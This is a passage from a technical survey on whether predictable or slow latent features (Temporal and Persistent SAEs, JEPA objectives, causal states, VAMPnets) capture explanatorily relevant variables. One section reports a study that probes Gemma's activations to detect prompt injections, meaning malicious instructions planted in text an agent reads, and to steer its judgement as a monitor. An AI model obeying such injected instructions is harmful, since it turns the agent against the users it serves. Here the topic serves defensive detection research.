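Researchers tested whether slow features track the subject of a text by joining four sentences from exam questions on biology, physics, business ethics and government. They took the states of the slowest 1 per cent of features, subtracted the average over the sequence, and computed the cosine similarity between every two tokens. The similarity averaged 0.57 higher for tokens from the same subject than for tokens from different subjects. The gap for a Temporal SAE's high-level features was 0.14.

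These figures come from one short sequence, and most of the difference comes from memory. A running average makes neighbouring tokens more similar whatever it averages, and the Temporal SAE has no memory. The activations of the same slow features had a gap of only 0.03 before they entered the states.

A better test is to add memory to a standard SAE that has already been trained. Luo and colleagues did this on Gemma and trained probes to identify the current subject. The score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a token from a given subject above a token from another subject, so random guessing would score 0.5.

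| Features | Variance explained (%) | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, all features averaged with $\kappa = 0.9$ | 25–33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard SAE, $\kappa_j$ learned afterwards | 73 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1 per cent consists of random features in the first two rows and the slowest features in the last two. With all features available, plain averaging gives the best subject probe, although it ruins the reconstruction. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating information about the subject in about 160 features, which a researcher can pick out by their $\kappa_j$ without any labels.

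The Persistent SAE's good reconstruction also depends partly on memory. Each of its states has about 560 non-zero entries on Gemma. When the decoder could read only the 20 largest, the Persistent SAE explained 69 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the standard SAE.

Slow features are harder to describe individually. When a language model predicted each feature's activations from a short description, it scored 0.79 on the slowest 1 per cent of features and 0.89 on the faster half. Fast features tend to activate on nouns and often respond to a fixed string, such as "all of". Slow features activate disproportionately at punctuation and conjunctions, where the current token gives little information about the topic they track.

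### Separating what the context explains from what is new

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, start from the observation that a language model's activations overlap heavily with those at earlier tokens. In their measurements, combinations of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current one. Their method, temporal feature analysis, therefore writes each activation as

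$$h_t \approx D(p_t + n_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the predictable part and $n_t$ the new part. An attention mechanism builds $p_t$ from the earlier tokens, and a sparse encoder computes $n_t$ from what remains. Only $n_t$ has to be sparse, so a rich context doesn't use up the limit on active features.

The current activation determines which earlier tokens the attention mechanism draws on. The "predictable" part is therefore what those tokens can supply once the current activation is known, not a forecast made before seeing it.

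On web text, the full method explained 79 per cent of the variance, the same as the best standard SAE. The attention mechanism trained alone explained 40 per cent. Within the full method, the predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17 per cent of the variance, compared with 66 per cent for the new part. A large component of an activation adds little to its variance if it hardly changes.

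When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma with half as much data, its reconstructions explained 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 73 per cent for their own SAE. Its attention mechanism also added about a billion parameters.

Dividing the code into predictable and new parts separates slow from fast content. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slowly and rapidly changing halves, then measured how closely each code's pattern of similarities between tokens matched that of each half. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the new part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs matched the fast half more closely, scoring about 0.54 with it and 0.36 with the slow half. On 50 artificial stories with known event boundaries, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and much less similar across events.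 Standard SAEs showed low similarity in both cases.

### Words that matter only briefly

A variable can last only briefly and still determine what a model does. In "the scan did not show a tumour", the word "not" reverses the meaning without changing the topic. In a long chain of reasoning, a model may abandon its plan at a single point.

The contrastive term of a Temporal SAE favors moving a brief feature out of the high-level group. Suppose a topic feature has the value 3 on two adjacent tokens, and a brief feature has the value 3 on the second token only. With both features in the high-level group, the cosine similarity between the two tokens is $3/\sqrt{18} \approx 0.71$. Moving the brief feature to the low-level group raises the similarity to 1. The reconstruction loss on the high-level group pushes the other way, because the features left in that group can no longer reproduce the second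 activation on their own.

The brief variable can remain in the dictionary in either case. In a Persistent SAE, it should get a feature with a small $\kappa_j$, but a researcher who looks only at the high-level or slow features will probably miss it. If the variable is also small or rare, the squared error gives it little weight, and it may not get a feature.

A word's effect can last longer than the word itself. For example, a language model that has read "not" may represent the negation through the rest of the clause. Slow features might capture the plans before and after a change, but not what prompted the change.

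Lubana and colleagues came closest to testing a word that changes the reading of a whole sentence, using garden-path sentences. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" for a noun, but it is the verb. They compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The relation between the codes for the subject and the verb stayed consistent across the two versions only for the part of the activation that is predictable from context. Standard SAEs tended to group the words according to the misleading reading. These results suggest that the predictable part contains the correct reading. But the test compared averages over phrases, so it doesn't show that any feature marks the decisive word or that the model uses it.

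Luo and colleagues studied *prompt injection*, an event that is brief in another sense. It occurs when text that an AI agent reads, such as an email, contains a malicious instruction. They gave Gemma records of an agent's work and trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text to detect an injection. They then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks so that the probe could not rely on the agent's misbehaviour.

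At the end of the injected text, the fast features and the standard SAEs gave the strongest signal. Their accuracy then fell towards chance, while the slow features kept more of the signal. The SAE's memory alone can't explain this unless some features are much slower than the listed examples, because at $\kappa_j = 0.918$ only 1.4 per cent of a state remains after 50 tokens. The slow features probably also activate again because Gemma's own activations still carry a trace of the injection, a possibility Luo and colleagues also raise.

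They also asked Gemma whether the record contained an injection, and shifted its activation along the direction the probe had found. The direction from the slow features changed the answer most consistently. This is evidence that the information can influence Gemma's judgement as a monitor, but not that it influenced the original agent.

Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues probed for negation, a single decisive token or a change of plan, and Lubana and colleagues' main experiments cover only the garden-path case. The preference for topics over grammar is well documented, but few experiments have tested how much it harms the recovery of brief variables.

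A latent-prediction objective might preserve information about words like "not" better than a persistence term does. "Not" may be hard to predict, but it helps predict what follows, so training a JEPA with a predictor could favor retaining it. The contrastive term in a Temporal SAE has no predictor, so it does not favor features for helping to predict what follows.

All three methods keep a decoder, so none of them tests this idea. A decoder-free version would encode each activation and predict the next latent from the current one, using a safeguard such as SIGReg, without reconstructing the activation. Lubana and colleagues came closest when they trained their attention mechanism alone, but its target was still the raw activation. Oursland trained an encoder without a decoder, but on handwritten digits and with no prediction term.

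### Training a text encoder by latent prediction

When the objective trains the language model itself, squared error rewards the encoder for giving valid continuations, such as "tea" and "coffee" after "a cup of", nearly the same latent. If the two words are equally likely and have latents at $1$ and $-1$, the best single prediction is $0$, with a squared error of $1$. Moving the latents to $0.1$ and $-0.1$ lowers the error to $0.01$. A better predictor can't achieve this, because the error left by the best prediction depends only on how far apart the two latents are.

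*The JEPA Paradox in Language* tests this argument by training an image JEPA on 100,000 photographs and a text JEPA on 100,000 sentences, with the same kind of loss and a similar training schedule. The estimated amount of information the visible text gave about the hidden latents stayed low throughout training, under 0.35 nats (about half a bit), while the corresponding estimate for images kept rising. The paper also measures the spread among valid continuations by using another language model to fill each gap in 16 ways. Midway through training, the spread was about twice as large for text as for images.

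The text JEPA then collapsed. On unseen sentences, its effective rank fell from about 4.7 to 1.6, and the spread among continuations shrank to a tenth of its earlier value. Low predictability came before the collapse, and the same pattern appeared in five separate runs.

In a second experiment, the paper trained encoders on 3 million sentences, froze them and measured their accuracy on two classification tasks.

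| Training | Sentiment, two classes (%) | Whether one sentence implies another, three classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden words (BERT) | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| Text JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| BYOL, words hidden | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| BYOL, words replaced | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| VICReg, words hidden | 63.1 | 43.9 |

The text JEPA performed at chance on both tasks. The two BYOL rows are the best evidence for the proposed cause. BYOL failed when words were hidden but not when some were replaced, and replacing words leaves fewer gaps to fill.

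The VICReg result suggests a second cause, the lack of a penalty on low variance. VICReg also worked with hidden words but had this penalty, whereas the text JEPA relied only on a slow target and a stop-gradient. The comparison is inexact because VICReg compares two damaged copies of a sentence instead of predicting each gap. Still, the experiment shows only that one kind of text JEPA fails, which leaves open whether latent prediction can work for text. The paper argues that SIGReg wouldn't guarantee success, because it controls the distribution of all latents together rather than the spread of valid continuations in a given context.

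### Adding latent prediction to an existing objective

LLM-JEPA, a method that Huang, LeCun and Balestriero published in 2026, keeps next-word prediction and adds a latent term. It needs two forms of the same content, such as a description in English and the matching computer code. As Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, present it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}} + \lambda\, d\big(g(f(\text{text})),\, f(\text{code})\big),$$

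where $f$ is the language model used as an encoder, $g$ a predictor and $d$ the cosine distance. Next-word prediction still requires the model to distinguish "tea" from "coffee". The target is also less ambiguous than a hidden word, since the description largely determines what the code should do.

Pu and colleagues fine-tuned a billion-parameter model to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected pattern exactly. On 2,000 artificial test examples, LLM-JEPA reached 68.8 per cent accuracy after the longest training. Their error counts imply about 56 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain varied with the random start, and when LLM-JEPA trained on more tokens, its accuracy averaged 62.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points.

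LLM-JEPA still made mistakes on examples whose two latents had a cosine similarity close to 1, so a good match between latents didn't guarantee a correct answer. This is understandable when one wrong character makes an answer fail, because two patterns can be almost the same and still differ in that character.

To address this, *ER-JEPA* stores earlier training examples and applies both losses to them again, which raised accuracy to 83.7 per cent. But a control that applied the extra losses to the current examples instead reached about 81 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't depend on revisiting old examples. The extra training also includes next-word prediction, so the latent term may not be responsible for the gain.

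Sengupta (2026), in *Representation Without Reward*, compared 22 additional losses on the same task and base model. Some straighten the latents' path from token to token. Others spread the latents out, contrast them with negatives, or predict one part of the answer's latents from another, using a slowly updated target and a stop-gradient. In the main experiments, training adjusted only small added matrices and left the original weights frozen.

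The best result was a gain of 2.5 percentage points from one of the straightening losses ($p = 0.003$), but no result remained statistically significant after Sengupta corrected for the number of comparisons. Two of the 22 losses passed a test at the 10 per cent level on one dataset, and three passed on the other. About two would pass on each dataset by chance if none of the losses had any effect.

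Several of the losses changed how the latents were spread out or how sharply their path curved. One loss acted on the model's predicted word probabilities so that it would affect the output, and its gradient agreed with that of ordinary training. In a repeat experiment that trained all the weights, this loss improved accuracy by only 0.04 and 0.52 percentage points on the two datasets, with five runs each.

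This doesn't contradict the gain from LLM-JEPA, because most of these losses work on a single text and Sengupta didn't test the full method with two forms of the same content. The audit also measured final accuracy, so it doesn't show whether such losses help a model learn from fewer examples, a benefit reported for the original straightening loss.

Sengupta contrasts the result with a study in which a similar straightening loss raised a planner's success by 20 to 60 per cent. That planner searched for actions by following gradients through the latent space, so the shape of the space affected every step. A language model's latents affect its answer only through the word it selects, and they can change a lot without changing that word.

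## When does predictability coincide with explanatory relevance?

A latent coordinate can be easy to predict without affecting the behaviour we want to explain, just as straightening a language model's latents can leave all of its answers unchanged. But there are serious theoretical reasons to think prediction can guide us to the right variables, and we can test this in a few sciences where experts already know which variables matter.

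### Causal states

The theoretical case comes from computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes. It groups together all the pasts that lead to the same expectations about the future:

$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \quad\text{if}\quad P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}) = P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}').$$

Each group is a *causal state*. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, and that no equally good summary has lower entropy. It is the only summary with both properties, apart from differences on pasts that have probability zero. The proofs assume that the process takes discrete values at discrete time steps and that its statistics don't change over time.

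One example is a sequence built by repeatedly adding either a single 0 or a pair of 1s, with equal probability. The first 1 of a pair must be followed by another 1, but either symbol can follow the second. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer therefore has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. An observer who remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can't tell which it is when all of them are 1s. Aiming for good prediction is enough here to recover a hidden variable that explains the sequence.

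The theory also handles the traffic light and the cyclist well. The light's present colour determines what the cyclist does next, and the cyclist's present behaviour adds no further information, so the causal state of the pair is just the state of the light. But the causal state of the whole video also includes the poster, because the poster will appear in every later frame. The causal state leaves out the flicker but includes everything that helps predict any later part of the video.

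Despite their name, causal states also need not identify causes. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters the theory "only in an extremely weak sense", meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another. Causal states therefore can't distinguish the traffic light from a pedestrian signal on the same timer.

### Trading size against prediction

Causal states can be expensive to store. The *past-future information bottleneck* looks for a summary $R$ that balances its size against what it reveals about the future:

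$$\max_R\; I(R;\text{future}) - \lambda\, I(\text{past};R).$$

Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, proved that the best summary approaches the causal states as $\lambda$, the weight on the summary's size, shrinks towards zero. When $\lambda$ is zero, size is not penalised, so keeping the whole past scores just as well. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* puts maximising information about the future first and minimising information about the past second.

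How far a summary can compress the past while still predicting the future depends on the process. In random sequences where two 0s never occur in a row, the last three symbols contain about 2.25 bits. The causal state, which records only whether the last symbol was a 0, contains 0.92 bits, so the other 59 per cent has no bearing on the future. Another process, which is harder to summarise, repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With pasts of three symbols and futures of two, Still and colleagues found that full prediction takes about 3 bits of memory to gain 0.23 bits about the future. The best four-state summary used a third of the memory and kept half of that information.

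With strong compression, the bottleneck favours slow variables. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) proved that the first feature the bottleneck keeps is approximately the slowest eigenfunction of the system's transition operator. The theorem assumes a memoryless system in a steady state, with a clear gap between the slowest eigenfunctions and the rest. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the trade-off between compression and prediction has an explicit formula for linear Gaussian systems, and the trade-off weight determines how many dimensions the summary should have.

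Schmitt and colleagues give the example of a particle jittering in a landscape with four wells, arranged as two neighbouring pairs. When the noise is weak, the particle stays in its well for a long time, and the best summary records which of the four wells it is in, using about 2 bits. Stronger noise makes it hop freely within a pair, so the only lasting fact is which pair it is in, and recording that takes about 1 bit. The same group applied a neural-network version of the method to microscope videos of cyanobacteria and found a variable that measures synchronisation across the colony, which a biologist might have hoped to discover.

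### Fixed and learned targets

These theories score a summary by what it reveals about future observations, which the encoder can't alter. A latent-prediction objective scores a latent by what it reveals about its own next value. In terms of information, the two scores are

$$\text{fixed target: } I(f(X);X'), \qquad\qquad \text{learned target: } I(f(X);f(X')).$$

The learned-target score can never exceed the fixed-target score, because $f(X')$ contains no more information than $X'$. But the two scores can favour different variables. Suppose the latent has room for one bit and can encode either the light or the cyclist. With a fixed target, the light scores 1 bit because it reveals what the cyclist will do, and the cyclist scores 0. With a learned target, both score 0. The light scores above 0 only if the latent also has room for the cyclist, as the argument for predictive closure requires.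 So a fixed target can find the explanation with one bit of latent capacity instead of two.

However, a fixed target doesn't prevent the objective from selecting the poster. One bit about the poster's appearance provides one bit about the next frame, so encoding it scores as well as encoding the light.

When the target is learned, a model can also succeed without representing the system at all. The simplest case is a constant encoder, but a network with memory could also count frames from one to a hundred and start again, producing a varied and perfectly predictable latent whatever the camera records. The response to reviewers published with *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* describes this danger. The paper's model has an encoder without memory, followed by a recurrent network that combines successive latents.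 The model predicts the encoder's output because a recurrent network that predicted its own output could "make up" a predictable series unrelated to the input.

*VJEPA* proves that latents learned by prediction can contain all the information needed for optimal control. It also points out that earlier work on JEPA planners assumed this without saying when it holds. The assumption fails for the JEPA that lost the random bit deciding an agent's reward.

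A learned target can work very well when the data are clean enough. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained their method, DySIB, on one-second videos of a simulated pendulum. DySIB encodes a past and a future window of frames with the same encoder. It maximises an InfoNCE estimate of the mutual information between the two latents and weakly penalises the information each latent holds about its frames.

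The information estimate stopped rising at two latent coordinates and two frames per window. Both numbers are correct, because a pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity, and measuring velocity requires two frames. When plotted, the latents formed a disc with a hole. The angle varied around the disc and the angular velocity varied along its radius. Probes needed only 4 to 8 training videos to read the angle accurately, but about 256 to read the angular velocity. For each setting, Martini and colleagues report the best of ten runs, which they chose using the information estimate, not the labels.

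In these videos, the same pendulum swings every time and nothing else moves, so whatever is predictable about the motion is also relevant to it. Martini and colleagues warn that static or slowly changing features would also be highly predictive. Gulati and Nemenman tested videos with fixed noise behind a pendulum and confirmed that such features can dominate what the model learns.

### Slow variables in molecules

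A simulation of a protein records the positions of its atoms at each step, and most of the motion is jitter. Chemists usually want to know which long-lived shapes the molecule takes and how often it switches between them. The variables that describe this switching are slow by definition. According to *Machine learning for molecular simulation* (2019), in one standard test molecule they are two backbone twist angles, $\phi$ and $\psi$.

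Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2017), in *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics*, trained networks to find such variables directly from simulations. A VAMPnet encodes the molecule's configuration at two times. Let $C_{00}$ and $C_{11}$ be the covariance matrices of the earlier and later latents, and $C_{01}$ the covariance between them. Training maximises the sum of the squared entries of a normalised covariance matrix:

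$$\big\lVert C_{00}^{-1/2}\,C_{01}\,C_{11}^{-1/2}\big\rVert_F^2.$$

For a single coordinate with mean zero, this score is $r^2$, the squared one-step correlation. For $k$ whitened coordinates, the best linear predictor has a squared error of $k$ minus the score. A VAMPnet with one shared encoder therefore solves the same problem as a JEPA with a linear predictor and perfect whitening.

Both fields also ran into the problem of collapse. Mardt and colleagues point out that minimising prediction error alone would allow complete collapse. *Machine Learning for Molecular Dynamics on Long Timescales* (2018) describes a related method that avoids this by including some features that training can't change, which amounts to fixing part of the target.

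VAMPnets performed as well as or better than the best hand-built methods. They are also easy to interpret. Their outputs are never negative and add up to 1, so each can be read as the probability that the molecule is in a particular state. In a test with a particle in two unequal wells, the network placed its five states to resolve the crossing between the wells, and the resulting model correctly predicted the long-term switching.

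This is the best evidence that predictability can identify an explanation, but chemists make choices that help it do so. They are already looking for slow changes. In a typical analysis, they also align the molecule or describe it by internal distances and angles, which removes its drift and rotation in the simulated box. Otherwise, those movements might be selected despite being irrelevant, like the poster.

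### Reconstructing a later frame

A *time-lagged autoencoder* encodes the present configuration and reconstructs a later one. Its target is fixed, which ought to help, but Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery*, showed that it can miss the slowest variable. Suppose the data consist of independent components with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and correlations $A_i$ across the time lag. If a linear model has one latent coordinate and keeps component $i$, its loss is

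$$\text{total variance} - \sigma_i^2A_i^2.$$

A component with variance 1 and correlation 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.90, while one with variance 4 and correlation 0.6 lowers it by 1.44. The model keeps the second, faster-changing component because its variance is larger. Whitening the input solves this problem for linear models, but not for nonlinear ones.

Chen and colleagues illustrate a nonlinear failure with a particle moving in two concentric, ring-shaped valleys separated by a barrier. Crossing from one ring to the other is the slowest process, with a timescale of about 104,600 steps. Movement around the rings is 22 times faster. With one latent coordinate and a lag of 3,000 steps, the autoencoder learned mostly the angle around the ring.

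Squared error favours encoding the angle over the ring. A particle known only to be in the outer ring could be anywhere around it, so the best guess of its later position is the centre, the same as for the inner ring. Knowing the ring therefore leaves the loss at 2, the total variance, while knowing the angle lowers it to about 1.44, close to the trained model's 1.48. A network that maximised the correlation of its latent over time correctly found the ring.

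The fixed target did worse than the learned one here because of how the autoencoder scores its target. By a rough calculation, if the particle spends half its time in each ring, knowing which ring it is in gives about 0.9 bits of information about the future, while knowing its angle gives about 0.4. A bottleneck that measured information in bits would therefore select the ring, even with a fixed target.

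In a simulation of alanine dipeptide, a molecule with two backbone angles, $\phi$ and $\psi$, Chen and colleagues changed what an autoencoder learned by changing how they presented the data. The molecule's slowest process involves $\phi$. They first plotted each configuration on a thin ring, with $\psi$ as the position around the ring and $\phi$ as a small shift in radius. The autoencoder learned $\psi$. When they swapped the angles, it learned $\phi$. The network that maximised correlation found the slowest process in both cases.

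Their remedy for one latent coordinate is to drop the decoder and minimise

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_t)-f(x_{t+\tau})\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var} f(x_t)} = 2(1-r),$$

which is the loss of a JEPA without a predictor. It gives the right answer here because the slowest variable is also the one chemists want.

### Neural activity and behaviour

Neuroscientists often want to explain a movement, and they can measure it alongside brain activity to check whether the most predictable patterns in the activity are the ones related to behaviour. But brain activity also reflects other processes, such as arousal and internal states, which may have strong dynamics. If arousal has a one-step correlation of 0.99 and a signal related to reaching has 0.9, a method limited to one variable will keep arousal.

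In 2021, Omid Sani, Maryam Shanechi and colleagues introduced preferential subspace identification to separate neural dynamics that are relevant to behaviour from those that are not. The method models neural activity with a hidden state that evolves linearly. To learn that state, it first finds the combinations of past neural activity that best predict future behaviour, then adds dimensions to explain the rest of the neural activity.

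They applied the method to recordings from two monkeys that reached for and grasped objects. The dynamics relevant to behaviour had far fewer dimensions than estimated with models fitted to neural activity alone. The method also found rotating patterns of activity that predicted the movements better than those from standard models did. Recordings from two other monkeys making eye movements gave similar results.

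Predictability thus did not coincide with relevance in real data, and a researcher needed a record of the behaviour to find the relevant activity. Even then, the method identifies activity that predicts movement but may not cause it. For example, a copy of the motor command sent to another brain area could predict the movement equally well.

### Belief states in transformers

Often the observations don't reveal a process's hidden state, and the best an observer can do is assign a probability to each possibility. This list of probabilities is a *belief state*. If $b$ is the present belief, written as a row, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that hidden state $i$ emits symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$, then the belief after seeing $x$ is

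$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Pasts that lead to the same belief imply the same future, so they belong to the same causal state.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of artificial processes with known hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the transformers' activations to the correct beliefs about the hidden state. For a process with three hidden states, the theory predicts that these beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered that fractal from the activations.

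They also used the process with two random bits and a third that depends on whether they match, which shows why predicting one symbol ahead may not be enough. Suppose an observer knows that the latest bit is the first in a group of three. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first bit helps determine the third, so the two pasts belong to different causal states. An observer who predicts only the next symbol could treat them alike. The transformers still distinguished such cases, with the information spread over several layers, presumably because later predictions depend on it.

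These results connect ordinary next-symbol prediction to internal variables that a researcher can interpret. But the target is fixed, so they aren't evidence about latent prediction. They also depend on knowing the hidden process, which nobody knows for natural text. A linear map is a probe, so it shows that the transformer represents the belief, but not that the transformer uses it.

### Four combinations

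A variable can be predictable, relevant, both, or neither. Here, predictable means that the present observation helps forecast the variable's next value.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | $\phi$, for explaining how alanine dipeptide changes shape | The poster, for explaining the cyclist |
| **Unpredictable** | The traffic light, for explaining the cyclist | The sensor's flicker, for explaining the cyclist |

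Prediction gives the right answer for $\phi$ and the flicker. The poster is a false positive, which a researcher may be able to recognise by examining the resulting variables. Missing the light is more serious, because a researcher can't examine a variable that the latent doesn't contain. Whether the latent leaves out the light depends on how much the light helps to predict other things in the latent.

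A reviewer of *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* similarly pointed out that movement in natural video is often hard to predict, so a network may retain what the objects are but lose how they move. The videos used to test the paper's model contained very predictable movement. Prediction distance also matters. On recorded speech, the model learned useful representations when it predicted eight steps ahead but not when it predicted one.

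Predictability is therefore the most reliable guide to explanatory relevance when the behaviour we want to explain is part of what the model has to predict, and the data contain few other regularities. The pendulum videos meet both conditions by design, and molecular simulations come close once chemists have removed drift and rotation. Raw brain recordings don't meet the second condition. We know much less about language model activations, because they contain many lasting patterns and we can't tell in advance which ones affect the output.

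### An intervention test

A direct comparison on a language model could settle part of this. The texts would contain four variables that the experimenter sets independently, and each text would end with a yes-or-no question:

- An instruction at the start to answer in French or English. It lasts throughout the text and affects the answer.
- The topic of some background paragraphs. It also lasts but has no bearing on the answer.
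- The word "not" or "indeed" in the key sentence, as in "the scan did not show a tumour". It is random and brief, and it decides between yes and no.
- The spelling "grey" or "gray", which is random, brief and irrelevant.

The experimenter would record the activations $h_t$ at one layer and train three models on them. An SAE reconstructs $h_t$ from its features $z_t$. A latent predictor uses $z_t$ to predict its own features $n$ tokens later, $z_{t+n}$. A raw forecaster uses $z_t$ to predict the later activation, $h_{t+n}$. Comparing the raw forecaster with the SAE would show the effect of predicting a later token, and comparing it with the latent predictor would show the effect of using a fixed target. (A transcoder also has a fixed target, but at a later layer instead of a later token.) A Temporal SAE, which combines reconstruction with persistence, would be a useful fourth model.

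Equal capacity means the same number of features, the same number active on each token and the same numerical precision. The latent predictor also needs a safeguard against collapse. SIGReg would be a poor choice because its Gaussian target has almost no exact zeros. Variance and covariance penalties would allow sparse features, but they don't penalise a feature that is a nonlinear function of another if the two are uncorrelated.

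The intervention itself could go as follows:

1. Fit a linear map $W$ from each model's features to the activations. Do this for all three models and ignore the SAE's own decoder, since the latent predictor has none.
2. Take two texts, $a$ and $b$, that differ in only one of the four variables. On practice pairs, find the ten features that differ most between the texts, and call this set $S$.
3. On new pairs, change only those features while the model reads text $a$, at every token from the difference onwards:
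$$\tilde h = h_a + W_S\,(z_b - z_a)_S.$$
4. Let $o$ be the log-odds of "yes" against "no", or of French against English, and compute
$$\text{effect} = \frac{o(\tilde h)-o(h_a)}{o(h_b)-o(h_a)}.$$

Here $o(h_b)$ is the result of copying the whole activation from text $b$. An effect of 1 means the ten features do as much as the whole activation, and an effect of 0 means they do nothing. For the topic and the spelling, the denominator should be close to zero, so the experimenter would report the change in the output instead of the ratio. Larger changes to an activation tend to have larger effects, so the comparison also needs random features, scaled to move the activation equally far.

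The latent predictor should do well on the language instruction, but it will probably also devote features to the topic. The word "not" is the most informative case. The SAE will represent it only if its direction in the activations is large or frequent enough, while training pushes the latent predictor to represent it only if it helps to predict later features. If changing the latent predictor's ten features flips the answer and changing the SAE's doesn't, prediction has found a relevant variable that reconstruction missed.

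A negative result would be harder to interpret. The linear map may suit the SAE better, because the SAE's training rewards features that add up to the activation. The language model may also hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Repeating the test with a nonlinear map and at several layers would help rule out these explanations.

The same models would permit a broader test on ordinary text, with no planted variables. For each feature, the experimenter could measure how accurately the present features predict its next value, how much it helps to predict the other features, and how much the model's output changes when it is set to zero. Among features of similar size, the rank correlation between each measure of prediction and the effect on the output would show how well predictability tracks relevance inside the model. Researchers could start with the features of an existing SAE,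 before training a latent predictor. If the correlations were close to zero, predictability would not help researchers decide which features to examine first.
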